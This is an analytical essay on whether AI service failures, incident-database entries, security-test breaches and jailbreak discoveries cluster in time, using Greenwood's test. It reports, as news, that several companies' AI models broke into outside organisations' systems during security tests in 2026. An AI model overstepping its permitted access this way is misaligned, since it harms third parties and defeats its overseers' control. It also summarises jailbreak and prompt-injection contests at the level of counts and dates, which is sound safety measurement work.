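Companies have different thresholds for publishing a fault. Mistral AI's *Connector deepwiki Degraded* is a public ticket for a fault that lasted 3 minutes and 42 seconds. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a four-minute overload of two models only after it had ended. StatusGator, which monitors other companies' status pages, describes a Claude Code fault that never appeared on the official page. Missing entries usually hide bursts, as in the earlier example of unreported failures. But if a company publishes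 small faults more readily during a bad week, when users are already complaining, this can create a burst in the log.

The number of tickets per fault also varies, even within one company. On 24 April 2026, Anthropic used one ticket for three brief failures of its model Claude Opus 4.7. The next day it opened three tickets for errors on the same model, opening the third six minutes after closing the second.

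For the AIDA registry, Wu collected 8,189 reports about 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026, and merging duplicates reduced them to 5,868 incidents. During a single outage on 10 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot opened 35 hourly tickets for its Kimi service. One such outage can decide the result of a test. In a year-long log with 100 random gaps, adding 34 tickets at hourly intervals raises the average CV² from 0.98 to about 1.65, well above the 5 percent threshold.

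Most of the duplicates concerned companies that make AI models. Merging reduced the number of reports by 42 percent for the 17 companies that train and serve their own models, and by 4 percent for the other providers. Anthropic's 1,529 reports became 727 incidents. By the duplication rule, its unmerged reports would have a CV² of about 3.2 even if the incidents were random. Some of these duplicates are copies of one ticket from several sources, so a single status page should contain fewer duplicates.

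Wu used complete linkage to merge reports that were close in time and concerned the same component. This method joins two groups only if every report in one is close enough to every report in the other, which prevents a long chain of reports from becoming one incident just because each is close to the next. However, any rule that uses closeness in time can also merge reports of separate faults, which removes real short gaps from the record.

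Wu dated each incident by the earliest reported start of the disruption. This suits Greenwood's test, which should measure the time between faults, not between announcements. But companies often don't report when a fault began. About 30 percent of the incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected had no entry for the start of the investigation, and 12 percent had only one entry, posted when the incident was over. The first announcement can come hours after the fault began. A fault in signing in with an Apple account began at 00:29 UTC on 14 November 2026, and Anthropic first posted about it at 07:11.

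### Failures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI

Chu and colleagues collected every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published by the end of August 2024. They reported the mean and median time between failures for each service, but didn't calculate G. In a long record of random failures, the median gap is 69 percent of the mean. A lower percentage means many short gaps and a few very long ones.

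| Service | Mean gap (days) | Median gap (days) | Median as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 5.64 | 1.99 | 35% |
| ChatGPT | 4.01 | 2.04 | 51% |
| DALL·E | 18.24 | 4.63 | 25% |
| OpenAI Playground | 39.93 | 16.80 | 42% |
| Anthropic API | 5.22 | 2.09 | 40% |
| Claude | 4.79 | 1.74 | 36% |
| Anthropic Console | 5.73 | 1.90 | 33% |
| Character.AI | 8.74 | 3.94 | 45% |

(An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model. DALL·E generates images, and the Playground and Console are websites for trying out models.)

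All eight services are well below 69 percent. Anthropic's services failed again within a day in 35 percent of cases, about twice the 17 percent that random failures with the same mean gap would give. These figures suggest that the failures clustered, but growth in use or split tickets could produce the same pattern.

The failure rate changed over time. OpenAI's weekly incident counts were correlated with its counts up to 12 weeks earlier, and Anthropic's with its counts up to seven weeks earlier. Correlations that last this long suggest slow changes in the rate, such as those caused by a service's growth, more than one failure causing the next. ChatGPT's monthly visits and incidents both rose over the period.

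Failures also followed a weekly cycle. OpenAI and Anthropic had more failures on weekdays, and Character.AI had fewer on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, perhaps because people use it mainly for leisure. All the services failed most often between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. A weekly cycle has a limited effect on the test. If the weekend failure rate is half the weekday rate, the changing-rate rule gives a CV² of 1.20, but only for a service that fails many times a day. When the gaps between failures last several days, much of the cycle averages out.

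About 72 percent of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, while 58 percent of OpenAI's affected only one. Pooling a company's service logs without merging entries for the same incident therefore counts many incidents more than once. If incidents occurred at random times, these shares would give a pooled CV² of about 4.2 for Anthropic and 2.2 for OpenAI.

Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between failures at different companies' services, but their own figures leave some doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on 24 percent of the days when Claude had one, compared with 11 percent of all days. However, they shared only seven outage days, and both services fail more on weekdays, which probably explains some of the overlap.

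### What links one failure to another

Outsiders rarely learn why a service failed, since by Wu's count 95 percent of status reports give no cause. Among the disruptions for developers that have a stated cause, 27 percent came from an outside cloud provider, 20 percent from a deployment or configuration change, 19 percent from overload, 15 percent from software bugs and 14 percent from network routing.

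Microsoft's internal records are more complete. Chen and colleagues attribute 27.2 percent of the severe AI incidents to infrastructure, 24.5 percent to configuration, 21.5 percent to bugs, 14.1 percent to customers using the service incorrectly and 12.7 percent to operators' mistakes. Ranganathan and colleagues, who used different categories, attribute 60 percent to the inference engine, the program that runs the model, usually because requests timed out or the system ran short of resources. Infrastructure accounts for 20 percent, model configuration for 16 percent and operations for 4 percent.

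Two failures in the same category can have different causes. For example, two crashes from unrelated bugs both count as code bugs, but fixing one bug wouldn't prevent the other crash. Failures depend on one another through links more specific than a shared category.

**Shared infrastructure.** On 11 March 2026, according to another page of *Incident History* (2026), Anthropic's main application database slowed down after routine maintenance. Requests to Claude.ai failed, and users couldn't sign in to Claude Code or the Console. If each service had its own ticket, this one fault would produce several entries with almost no time between them. Companies can limit this by isolating their systems. In the study by Ranganathan and colleagues, 150 of the 156 incidents affected a single endpoint, which is an address where customers send requests to a model.

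A new software release can introduce several bugs at once, so failures may bunch after it even if a different bug causes each one. Releases can also space failures evenly. If every weekly release breaks something and engineers reverse it within hours, the failures come a week apart and G is low. Reversing a change is a common remedy, and it ended 15.2 percent of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed.

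**Load peaks.** Ranganathan and colleagues describe how sudden surges in requests overwhelmed image-processing models, causing requests to fail or time out. Measuring time in requests instead of days doesn't remove this kind of cluster. That rescaling assumes each request is equally likely to fail, but in an overloaded service the chance of failure rises with the number of requests. Any clustering that remains after rescaling could therefore be due to a shortage of capacity.

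**Retries.** Software often resends failed requests. These retries add load to a service that may already have too much, so they can prolong an overload or cause another. In some cases that Ranganathan and colleagues describe, users received a timeout error although the model went on to finish the answer. Resending such a request would make the model do the same work twice. When a fault is very brief, however, the retry may succeed, and the failure may never be logged.

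**Failed repairs.** Engineers under time pressure often remove the symptom before they find the fault. Bugs caused 21.5 percent of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, but code changes ended only 7.6 percent of the incidents. A fault left in place can soon cause another failure. On 12 March 2026, Anthropic opened three tickets within 52 minutes for errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It closed the first after six minutes and the second after 20, while the third stayed open for more than three hours. This pattern is consistent with a single fault that returned twice, but the tickets don't include a cause.

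Outages also have an effect in the opposite direction. A service that is already down can't go down again, so a three-hour outage rules out very short gaps and makes the record slightly more even.

### Fifteen incidents in August 2026

Anthropic's status page shows the current day and the previous fourteen days. On 26 August 2026, it listed fifteen incidents, all between 12 and 24 August (Anthropic, 2026). The table gives the time, in UTC, of the first post about each incident.

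| | First post | What failed | Gap since the previous post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wed 12 Aug, 13:50 | Several models | |
| 2 | Thu 13 Aug, 14:33 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | 24 h 43 min |
| 3 | Fri 14 Aug, 00:36 | Claude Code on the web | 10 h 3 min |
| 4 | Fri 14 Aug, 07:58 | The status page itself | 7 h 22 min |
| 5 | Fri 14 Aug, 20:30 | API, Claude Code and Cowork | 12 h 32 min |
| 6 | Fri 14 Aug, 23:57 | Fable 5 and other services | 3 h 27 min |
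| 7 | Sun 16 Aug, 21:58 | Signing in | 46 h 1 min |
| 8 | Mon 17 Aug, 13:56 | Claude Opus 5 | 15 h 58 min |
| 9 | Tue 18 Aug, 16:20 | Several models, mainly Opus 5 | 26 h 24 min |
| 10 | Wed 19 Aug, 09:42 | Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 | 17 h 22 min |
| 11 | Thu 20 Aug, 18:32 | Links to Google's services | 32 h 50 min |
| 12 | Thu 20 Aug, 19:16 | Some models | 44 min |
| 13 | Mon 24 Aug, 05:06 | Several models | 81 h 50 min |
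| 14 | Mon 24 Aug, 17:12 | Signing in | 12 h 6 min |
| 15 | Mon 24 Aug, 20:11 | Access to Claude.ai, including signing in | 2 h 59 min |

The fourteen gaps between the first post and the last total 17,661 minutes. Their squares add up to 44.05 million, so G = 44.05 million/17,661² = 0.1412, and CV² = 14 × 0.1412 − 1 = 0.98. Random records with fourteen gaps have an average CV² of 0.87, and the 5 percent threshold is 1.631, so the incidents show no significant clustering.

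Two pairs of tickets may each describe a single failure. Anthropic posted the fifth and sixth tickets almost three and a half hours apart, but according to its later updates the disruptions began at 20:14 and 20:00, and they overlapped. The last two tickets both concern brief sign-in problems on the same day. If we merge each pair and keep the earlier post, thirteen incidents and twelve gaps remain, G is 0.1478 and CV² is 0.77.

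A more aggressive merger would also combine the eighth, ninth and tenth tickets, which all involve errors on Opus 5 on three successive days and might come from one recurring fault. This leaves eleven incidents and raises CV² to 0.92, because a gap of more than three days now separates the merged incident from the next one.

| Version of the record | Gaps | CV² | 5 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
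| First posts | 14 | 0.98 | 1.631 |
| Stated start times, where available | 14 | 1.02 | 1.631 |
| First posts, two pairs merged | 12 | 0.77 | 1.641 |
| Opus 5 tickets merged as well | 10 | 0.92 | 1.645 |

None of the versions shows significant clustering. The result is the same over a fixed window that doesn't depend on the incidents, the fourteen full days from 12 to 25 August. CV² for that window is 0.87 before the two pairs are merged and 0.70 afterwards.

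The result doesn't rule out a common cause. If a single fault caused the Opus 5 errors, it did so about once a day, and failures a day apart do little to raise G in a record where the average gap is 21 hours. Fifteen incidents are also too few to detect anything but strong clustering.

Two weekend gaps between failures, one from late Friday to Sunday evening and the other from Thursday evening to Monday morning, account for 72 percent of G. If people use Claude less at weekends, measuring the gaps by number of requests instead of time would shorten both and probably lower G further. This correction requires Anthropic's request counts.

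Merging tickets requires evidence about the faults, because merging by time alone can change the result. Anthropic (2026) lists 27 incidents for the two weeks from 27 May 2026, including five opened within twelve hours on 1 June. The gaps between incidents have a CV² of 1.01, close to the random average. If we merge every ticket opened less than four hours after the previous one, 17 incidents remain and CV² falls to 0.38, less than half the random average for that many gaps.

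The merging rule removes every gap shorter than four hours, so it makes any record more even. In a long random record with the same average gap, it would lower CV² from 1 to about 0.54. The merged log is therefore not evidence that the incidents were unusually regular. The usual thresholds don't apply to a log merged this way, and a company that uses such a rule has to apply it to every simulated record too.

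## Public incident reports

A status page lists faults that a company has noticed in its own service and chosen to publish. Public incident databases cover a wider range of failures, from car crashes to deepfake scams, but they rely on journalists to report the failures and on other people or software to collect the reports. The dates in such a database therefore depend on how failures are reported and collected as well as on how AI systems behave.

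### From a harm to a database entry

According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), an incident has to pass six filters to reach a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and get the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit its definition of an incident. The losses multiply, so if half of the harms that reached each filter passed it, one in 64 would enter the database.

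Some incidents are much more likely to be reported than others. The press will probably cover a chatbot's shocking answer to an American user if the user posts it online. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English is less likely to be reported, because the harm is spread thinly, nobody can afford to sue, and the model may be replaced before anyone notices the pattern.

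The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who submit news articles and other documents through a web form. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event under one incident. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. The database had grown to 1,460 incidents by the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote.

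The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of volunteers. It takes clusters of related articles from a news-tracking platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly have led to an incident) and irrelevant stories. It had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues checked. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it may count a follow-up article published a week later as a new incident.

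The monitor can put articles about the same incident in separate entries even when they were published on the same day. When Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into another company's system during a security test, the monitor created two entries dated 6 August, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) and *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026).

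Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A test of the 85 original entries would mostly have measured news coverage of those four cases.

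The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its editors sometimes file several closely related events under one title, which removes real short gaps from the data. There is no agreed rule for such cases. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists as unsolved whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Analysts have to decide this before they can calculate k for Greenwood's test.

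### Three dates for one incident

Each incident has a date when it occurred, a date when somebody first reported it publicly and a date when it entered the database. The value of G can depend on which of these dates is used.

Suppose our company's twelve failures were harmful enough to make the news. A newspaper investigation reveals the first eight on day 50, and the press reports each of the other four a day after it happens. A volunteer adds new reports to a database every two weeks.

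| Date used | Days | G | CV² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 3, 5, 19, 36, 37, 39, 41, 44, 58, 64, 74, 80 | 0.128 | 0.66 |
| Publication | 50 (eight failures), 59, 65, 75, 81 | 0.391 | 4.09 |
| Entry | 56 (eight failures), 70 (two), 84 (two) | 0.500 | 5.50 |

For thirteen gaps, the 5 percent threshold for G is about 0.203. The failures themselves show no clustering, but G is far above the threshold for both their publication dates and their entry dates. These dates do cluster, though the cause is a newspaper investigation and a volunteer's routine rather than a fault in the model.

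Tests of an incident database should use dates of occurrence where they exist. Often they don't, or the database gives only a month. A lawsuit may describe harm that built up over thousands of messages, which has no single date of occurrence.

### Seventy-five self-driving incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026) applied disease surveillance methods to incident reports. It allows a comparison between press coverage and a record that companies are legally required to keep. Abraham and colleagues took 75 self-driving car incidents, with 565 reports in total, from the AI Incident Database. The incidents ran from July 2014 to February 2025, and 57 percent of the months had none.

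The mean delay between an incident and a report was 170 days, but most reports came much sooner. The curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days and a very long tail. By this curve, if ten reports covered incidents from the same day, about six would appear within a month and one would take more than a year. Delays this uneven could spread the reports of a burst of failures over so many months that no test of publication dates would detect the burst.

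Multiple reports of the same incident have the opposite effect. The 75 incidents average 7.5 reports each. If all the reports on an incident appeared on the same day, a test that treated each report as an event would give a CV² of about 14, even if the incidents occurred at random times.

Monthly counts show a similar contrast. If events occur at random at a constant rate, the variance of their monthly counts should be about equal to the mean. When Abraham and colleagues counted incidents by date of occurrence, the variance was 1.2 times the mean. In 19 out of 20 random records of this length, the ratio would fall between about 0.75 and 1.25, so the incidents look close to random. Elsewhere they give ratios of 12 to 14 for their data, but those ratios fit monthly counts of reports much better than counts of incidents.

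In one model, incidents became more frequent over the period when counted by date of occurrence but less frequent when counted by date of report.

#### The comparison with mandatory reports

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and its total miles each year, so neither figure depends on press coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared 793 of these collision reports with the incidents in the database.

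From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12. Shifting the database by two months, to allow for late reporting, raised the correlation to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. No other shift of up to six months in either direction gave a higher correlation, so a simple delay doesn't explain the mismatch.

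They also used each series to sort the months into six phases, such as "Rare Occurrence" and "Rapid Expansion". The two series gave the same phase in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance.

The clearest disagreement between the incident database and reported collisions came in October 2023, when the operator Cruise suspended its service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database's average for the next six months rose slightly because the suspension attracted heavy coverage. The rise was not statistically significant, but anyone relying on the database would have missed the large fall in collisions.

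The comparison is somewhat unfair because the database was never meant to list every minor collision. It also includes incidents outside California and some that weren't crashes, such as a navigation app's directions during a wildfire. Even a perfect record of newsworthy incidents might not closely follow the number of collisions. But a company or regulator that wants to find clusters of collisions can't use the database in place of the state's reports.

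#### Corrections for delay, use and attention

Abraham and colleagues tried to correct the counts in three ways. One was nowcasting, which scales up the counts for recent months to allow for reports that haven't arrived yet. They applied it to the last six months of the self-driving car record. Nowcasting can improve estimates of monthly incident counts, but it doesn't supply the missing dates, so it can't correct the gaps between incidents that Greenwood's test uses.

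To correct for use, Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Incidents per month stayed roughly flat, while incidents per million miles fell slightly. They think growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the incidents they observed. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and some incidents happened outside California. The mileage figures could also be used to rescale time, at least for those four years.

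Nobody counts how often people use deepfake software, so they used the popularity of eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub as a substitute. They corrected for attention with the number of Google searches for "deepfake". When searches were one standard deviation higher, the model predicted 88 percent more incidents, but this effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

A correction for attention can also remove a real cluster. A serious burst of deepfake fraud would make more people search for "deepfake", so the model would attribute some of the extra incidents to publicity. Abraham and colleagues made no such correction for self-driving cars, arguing that surges in coverage are brief. The Cruise suspension suggests that even a brief surge can matter when a typical month has at most one incident.

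Shrinking reporting delays can also make the deepfake data look clustered. Before 2019, incidents often took years to reach the database, but since 2021 the median delay has been one day. When delays shorten this much, old incidents appear at the same time as new ones, so the publication dates bunch even if the incidents were evenly spread.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the corrected counts are not enough to measure risk. They warn that without a great deal of work on how widely people use AI systems, incident reports are likely to convince people that AI is becoming more dangerous when it is only becoming more common. They recommend that experts use the counts as one source of evidence among several.

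The self-driving reports, for example, show three turning points. Waymo's first incident in California came in February 2016, Cruise's arrival became visible in the reports in June 2022, and Cruise left the roads in October 2023. These details are missing from the monthly totals.

### Who submits the reports

The AI Incident Database depends on a small number of people. By 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and Mengesha and colleagues attribute 4,932 of them (84 percent) to 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. Richards and colleagues found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports while most had submitted only one, and that the most active were current or former editors. The database has a leaderboard to encourage submissions.

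One busy volunteer can therefore change the result of a test that uses entry dates. Adding 17 old incidents in one afternoon creates 16 gaps of almost zero. As with duplicate tickets, this is enough to raise the average CV² of a record with 99 entries just above the 5 percent threshold, even if the other entries came at random. A volunteer's holiday also distorts the result by leaving a long gap. A researcher could check for these effects by removing the most active contributor's submissions and rerunning the test.

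Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some search more widely with keyword alerts or translation software. Both databases are biased towards dramatic events reported in English. A fault that harms people in twenty countries in the same week might therefore produce only one or two entries, too few to form a cluster.

### How attention changes the record

Changes in media attention can create false clusters in the record. After a famous case, journalists look for similar ones and editors are more willing to print them, so several unrelated incidents may appear within weeks. If editors instead missed incidents at random, the record would contain fewer clusters but no false ones.

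The databases can add to this themselves. Early in 2026, the AI Incident Database published a blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues report that four days later the *Guardian* ran an article with a headline about industrial-scale fraud and attributed the finding to a "study". Such coverage can prompt more victims to come forward and more volunteers to submit their stories.

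Over longer periods, attention may fade as failures become ordinary. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database with business spending on access to the most advanced models. Between 2023 and 2025, recorded incidents roughly doubled while spending grew 25-fold. AI may have become safer per dollar spent, but the press may also have stopped covering routine failures. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of extra attention.

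This makes it hard to correct for use. If both incidents and spending had grown linearly by these amounts, rescaling time by spending would raise the average CV² to about 1.2 in a long record, because the early incidents would be closer together in rescaled time. The test would detect a fall in reported incidents per dollar, whether it happened because models improved or because editors lost interest.

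### Legal deadlines

Mandatory reports should be less sensitive to attention, but their deadlines could also create clusters. If a law required companies to report each month's incidents on the first day of the next month, the filing dates would bunch every month.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU's AI Act allows 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition of a reportable incident.

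Each of these deadlines runs from when the company learns of the incident, so they create no common filing date. A constant delay before filing wouldn't change the gaps, and a varying one would only blur bursts shorter than two weeks. Deadlines can still coincide when one review uncovers several old incidents. The number of filings will also jump when a new law takes effect, so the test window shouldn't include that date.

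Outsiders may never be able to run such a test. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the European reports go to different authorities, which don't have to combine or publish them, and that the two American laws don't require public disclosure either. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

### Four companies' disclosures in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The incidents were spread over a much longer period than the two months in which they were disclosed.

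Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, made the incident public on 16 July, when it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It didn't yet know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July.

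Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July in response to OpenAI's disclosure, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April, and published them on 30 July. In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered a set of tests that its first search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which it disclosed on 9 September.

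Meta's case became public through the press. The Information ran *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* as an exclusive. Gold reported for CNN, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that a spokesperson had confirmed the incident on 5 August. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full account later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of a Claude model.

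Google's incidents were the last to become public. They happened in May, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) credits *The Wall Street Journal* with the first report, which Google confirmed on 18 September. By then, Google was one of the only large AI developers that hadn't disclosed a lapse of this kind, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

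Four of the disclosures can be matched with at least a month of occurrence:

| Disclosure | Occurred | Disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9–13 July | 21 July | 12 days from the start |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Earliest in April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | 9 September | 7 to 8 months |
| Google | May | 18 September | About 4 months |

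The order is almost reversed. The oldest incident was the third to become public, and the most recent was the first.

#### Whether one disclosure led to the others

Anthropic says it conducted its review because of OpenAI's disclosure. The same effort later led it to disclose the fourth incident. This is contagion among reports, because one announcement made others more likely even though the incidents had already happened.

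The evidence is weaker for Meta and Google. Both confirmed their incidents after OpenAI and Anthropic had made such incidents newsworthy, which gave journalists a reason to ask every other developer about them. But neither company is known to have said that a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records. Political pressure was also growing. In August, a letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure requirements for tests of advanced models.

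#### Too few events for a test

Four events are too few for a useful test, but they show how much the result depends on whether incidents are dated by occurrence or by disclosure. The window here runs from 1 January to 30 September, and the three incidents without an exact date are placed in the middle of their months. The dates of occurrence give G = 0.254, below the average of 0.333 for five gaps between randomly timed events. Placing those three incidents on other days in the same months could raise G to 0.35 at most, which is still close to average. The dates of disclosure give G = 0.574, with a p-value of about 0.02.

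That p-value deserves little weight. The disclosures attracted attention because they came close together, so the window wasn't chosen in advance. Also, most of G comes from the 202 days before OpenAI's announcement. None of the four companies disclosed an incident during those days, although the January, April and May incidents had already happened. If we measure from the first disclosure to the last, only three gaps remain and G is 0.529, close to the average of 0.5 for randomly timed disclosures.

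With the announcements by Meta and the UK institute added, the clustering is still not significant at the 5 percent level. The six dates leave five gaps between the first disclosure and the last, giving G = 0.406, which is below the threshold of about 0.51.

The incidents may also share a cause that does not show in either set of dates. Anthropic's four incidents, like Meta's and Google's, happened in tests that involved the same outside firm, Irregular. Willison (2026) also links the firm to an incident that OpenAI disclosed. Investigators learned about the firm from the companies' accounts of what went wrong, and a test of the dates of occurrence would have found nothing unusual.

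## Discoveries of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce something its safeguards should refuse. Its only date is the day somebody searched for it and found it, whereas the security-test incidents of 2026 happened on particular dates, even though the public learned of some of them months later.

A jailbreak can be discovered days after the weakness it uses first appears. From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get forbidden answers to eight questions from a specially protected version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic didn't change the safeguards during the test, so every weakness those four used had been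 there on the first day.

Greenwood's test would nevertheless find that the four passes cluster. They leave five gaps, and the first lasted at least five of the seven days. G is therefore at least 0.53, whenever the passes occurred in the last two days, which is above the 5 percent threshold of about 0.51. Nobody chose the window after the fact. But the cluster came from the people looking for jailbreaks, not from a new fault. A full pass required eight successes, so an early one was unlikely, and by the sixth day people had practised for most of a week. Anthropic had also announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on 5 February.

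### What sets the dates

A new model attracts people who want to be the first to break it, so gaps between discoveries are short after a release and lengthen as interest fades. If the searchers work separately, the release changes only the rate of discovery, and the discoveries remain independent. A release can also close old jailbreaks all at once. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes checking the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, so searchers may need new ideas, which would lengthen the first gaps.

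Contests and bounties shorten the gaps between discoveries while they are open, and may lengthen them beforehand. OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 scheduled testing for 28 April to 27 July 2026 (Failure First, *AI Safety Research Digest*, 2026). Anyone who found a jailbreak a week early had a reason to keep it until the bounty opened. A fixed schedule changes only the rate of discoveries, but a prize for the first success can make discoveries depend on one another. The bounty offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines as one that reliably works on the vast majority of queries in a domain. Once somebody wins, the others have less reason to continue, so one discovery lengthens the gap before the next.

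Once a jailbreak is published, other people can adapt it within hours, so the gaps between discoveries shorten and the discoveries are no longer independent. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one system, while developing a new jailbreak for another system, released six months later, took over 7 hours. The second system also had better safeguards, so publication explains only part of the difference.

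Patching jailbreaks lengthens the gaps between discoveries. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, the safety document for that model, explains that the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, applies a fix and tests again. If the fix blocks a whole family of jailbreaks, the discovery that led to it prevents later ones in that family, so discoveries aren't independent. A quick patch lowers G by preventing a run of variants, while a slow patch may raise it because people find the variants first and a quiet period follows. As AISI points out, developers can't patch jailbreaks in models whose files anyone can download, so variants of those can keep appearing.

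Embargoes change the recorded dates of discoveries. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's testers share the problems they find with the companies. OpenAI has also given them access to non-public prototypes of its safeguards. A constant delay would leave the gaps between recorded dates unchanged, but a company may describe several months of discoveries in one document on launch day. The gaps between those discoveries then shrink to zero and the gap before them grows, so the recorded dates depend on one another even if the discoveries were independent.

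### Hours of search instead of days

For jailbreaks, the exposure is the effort people put into searching, so measuring gaps in hours of search is the equivalent of counting requests.

In an invented example, outside researchers spend 30 hours a week looking for jailbreaks in our company's model, except in the seventh week of the quarter, when a contest raises the total to 970 hours. They find one jailbreak for every 100 hours of search.

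| Invented figures | Hours of search | Jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–6 | 180 | 1 |
| Week 7, with the contest | 970 | 10 |
| Weeks 8–12 | 150 | 1 |

Ten of the twelve discoveries fall in one week. With gaps measured in calendar time, G is 0.226 and CV² is 1.93, above the 5 percent threshold of 1.64, so the company would conclude that the discoveries cluster. With gaps measured in hours of search, all thirteen are equal, so G is at its minimum of 0.077. The model was no easier to break during the contest than before it. Real gaps would vary more, even if every hour of search were equally productive.

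### Contests that recorded effort

Several real records include some measure of effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest on the platform of Gray Swan, a security company, with new targets every week. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later contest on the same platform. It tested an attack closely related to jailbreaking, in which the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analyse a shorter contest with eleven challenges in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*. Anthropic ran a two-month bounty before its public test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on the search for jailbreaks in a later version of the same safeguards.

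| Record | People | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bounty (Sharma and colleagues) | 183 | About 4,700 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public test, 3–10 February 2025 (Anthropic) | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Four full passes, one of them universal |
| Contest, 8 March–6 April 2025 (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 |
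| Contest, ten days in September 2025 (Bozdemir and colleagues) | 217 | Not given in hours | 98% solved the first challenge, 34% the last |
| Later safeguards (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | Not given | Over 1,700 hours | No full answers to all eight questions |
| Contest in three waves (Dziemian and colleagues) | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 |

Only Anthropic's public test has dates of success, and those are exact only to the day. Anthropic didn't publish how many hours people spent searching each day, but we can check how uneven the searching would have to be to explain the result. If people searched equally on all seven days and every hour was equally productive, four independent passes would all fall in the last two days 0.7 percent of the time. If half of the searching happened in those two days, the figure would be 6 percent. So more searching near the end could explain much of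 the cluster.

The published totals don't show whether there was a rush. According to The Decoder's *Jailbreak update*, Jan Leike of Anthropic announced the first full pass on 9 February and put the effort so far at 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages. Anthropic later gave almost the same figures for the whole test, so they are too rough to show how much searching came after it.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the total hours in the earlier bounty from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90 percent interval of 3,242 to 7,417. An error in the total would matter less than it seems, because G uses only each gap's share of it, but a test needs a reliable record of how the effort was distributed over time.

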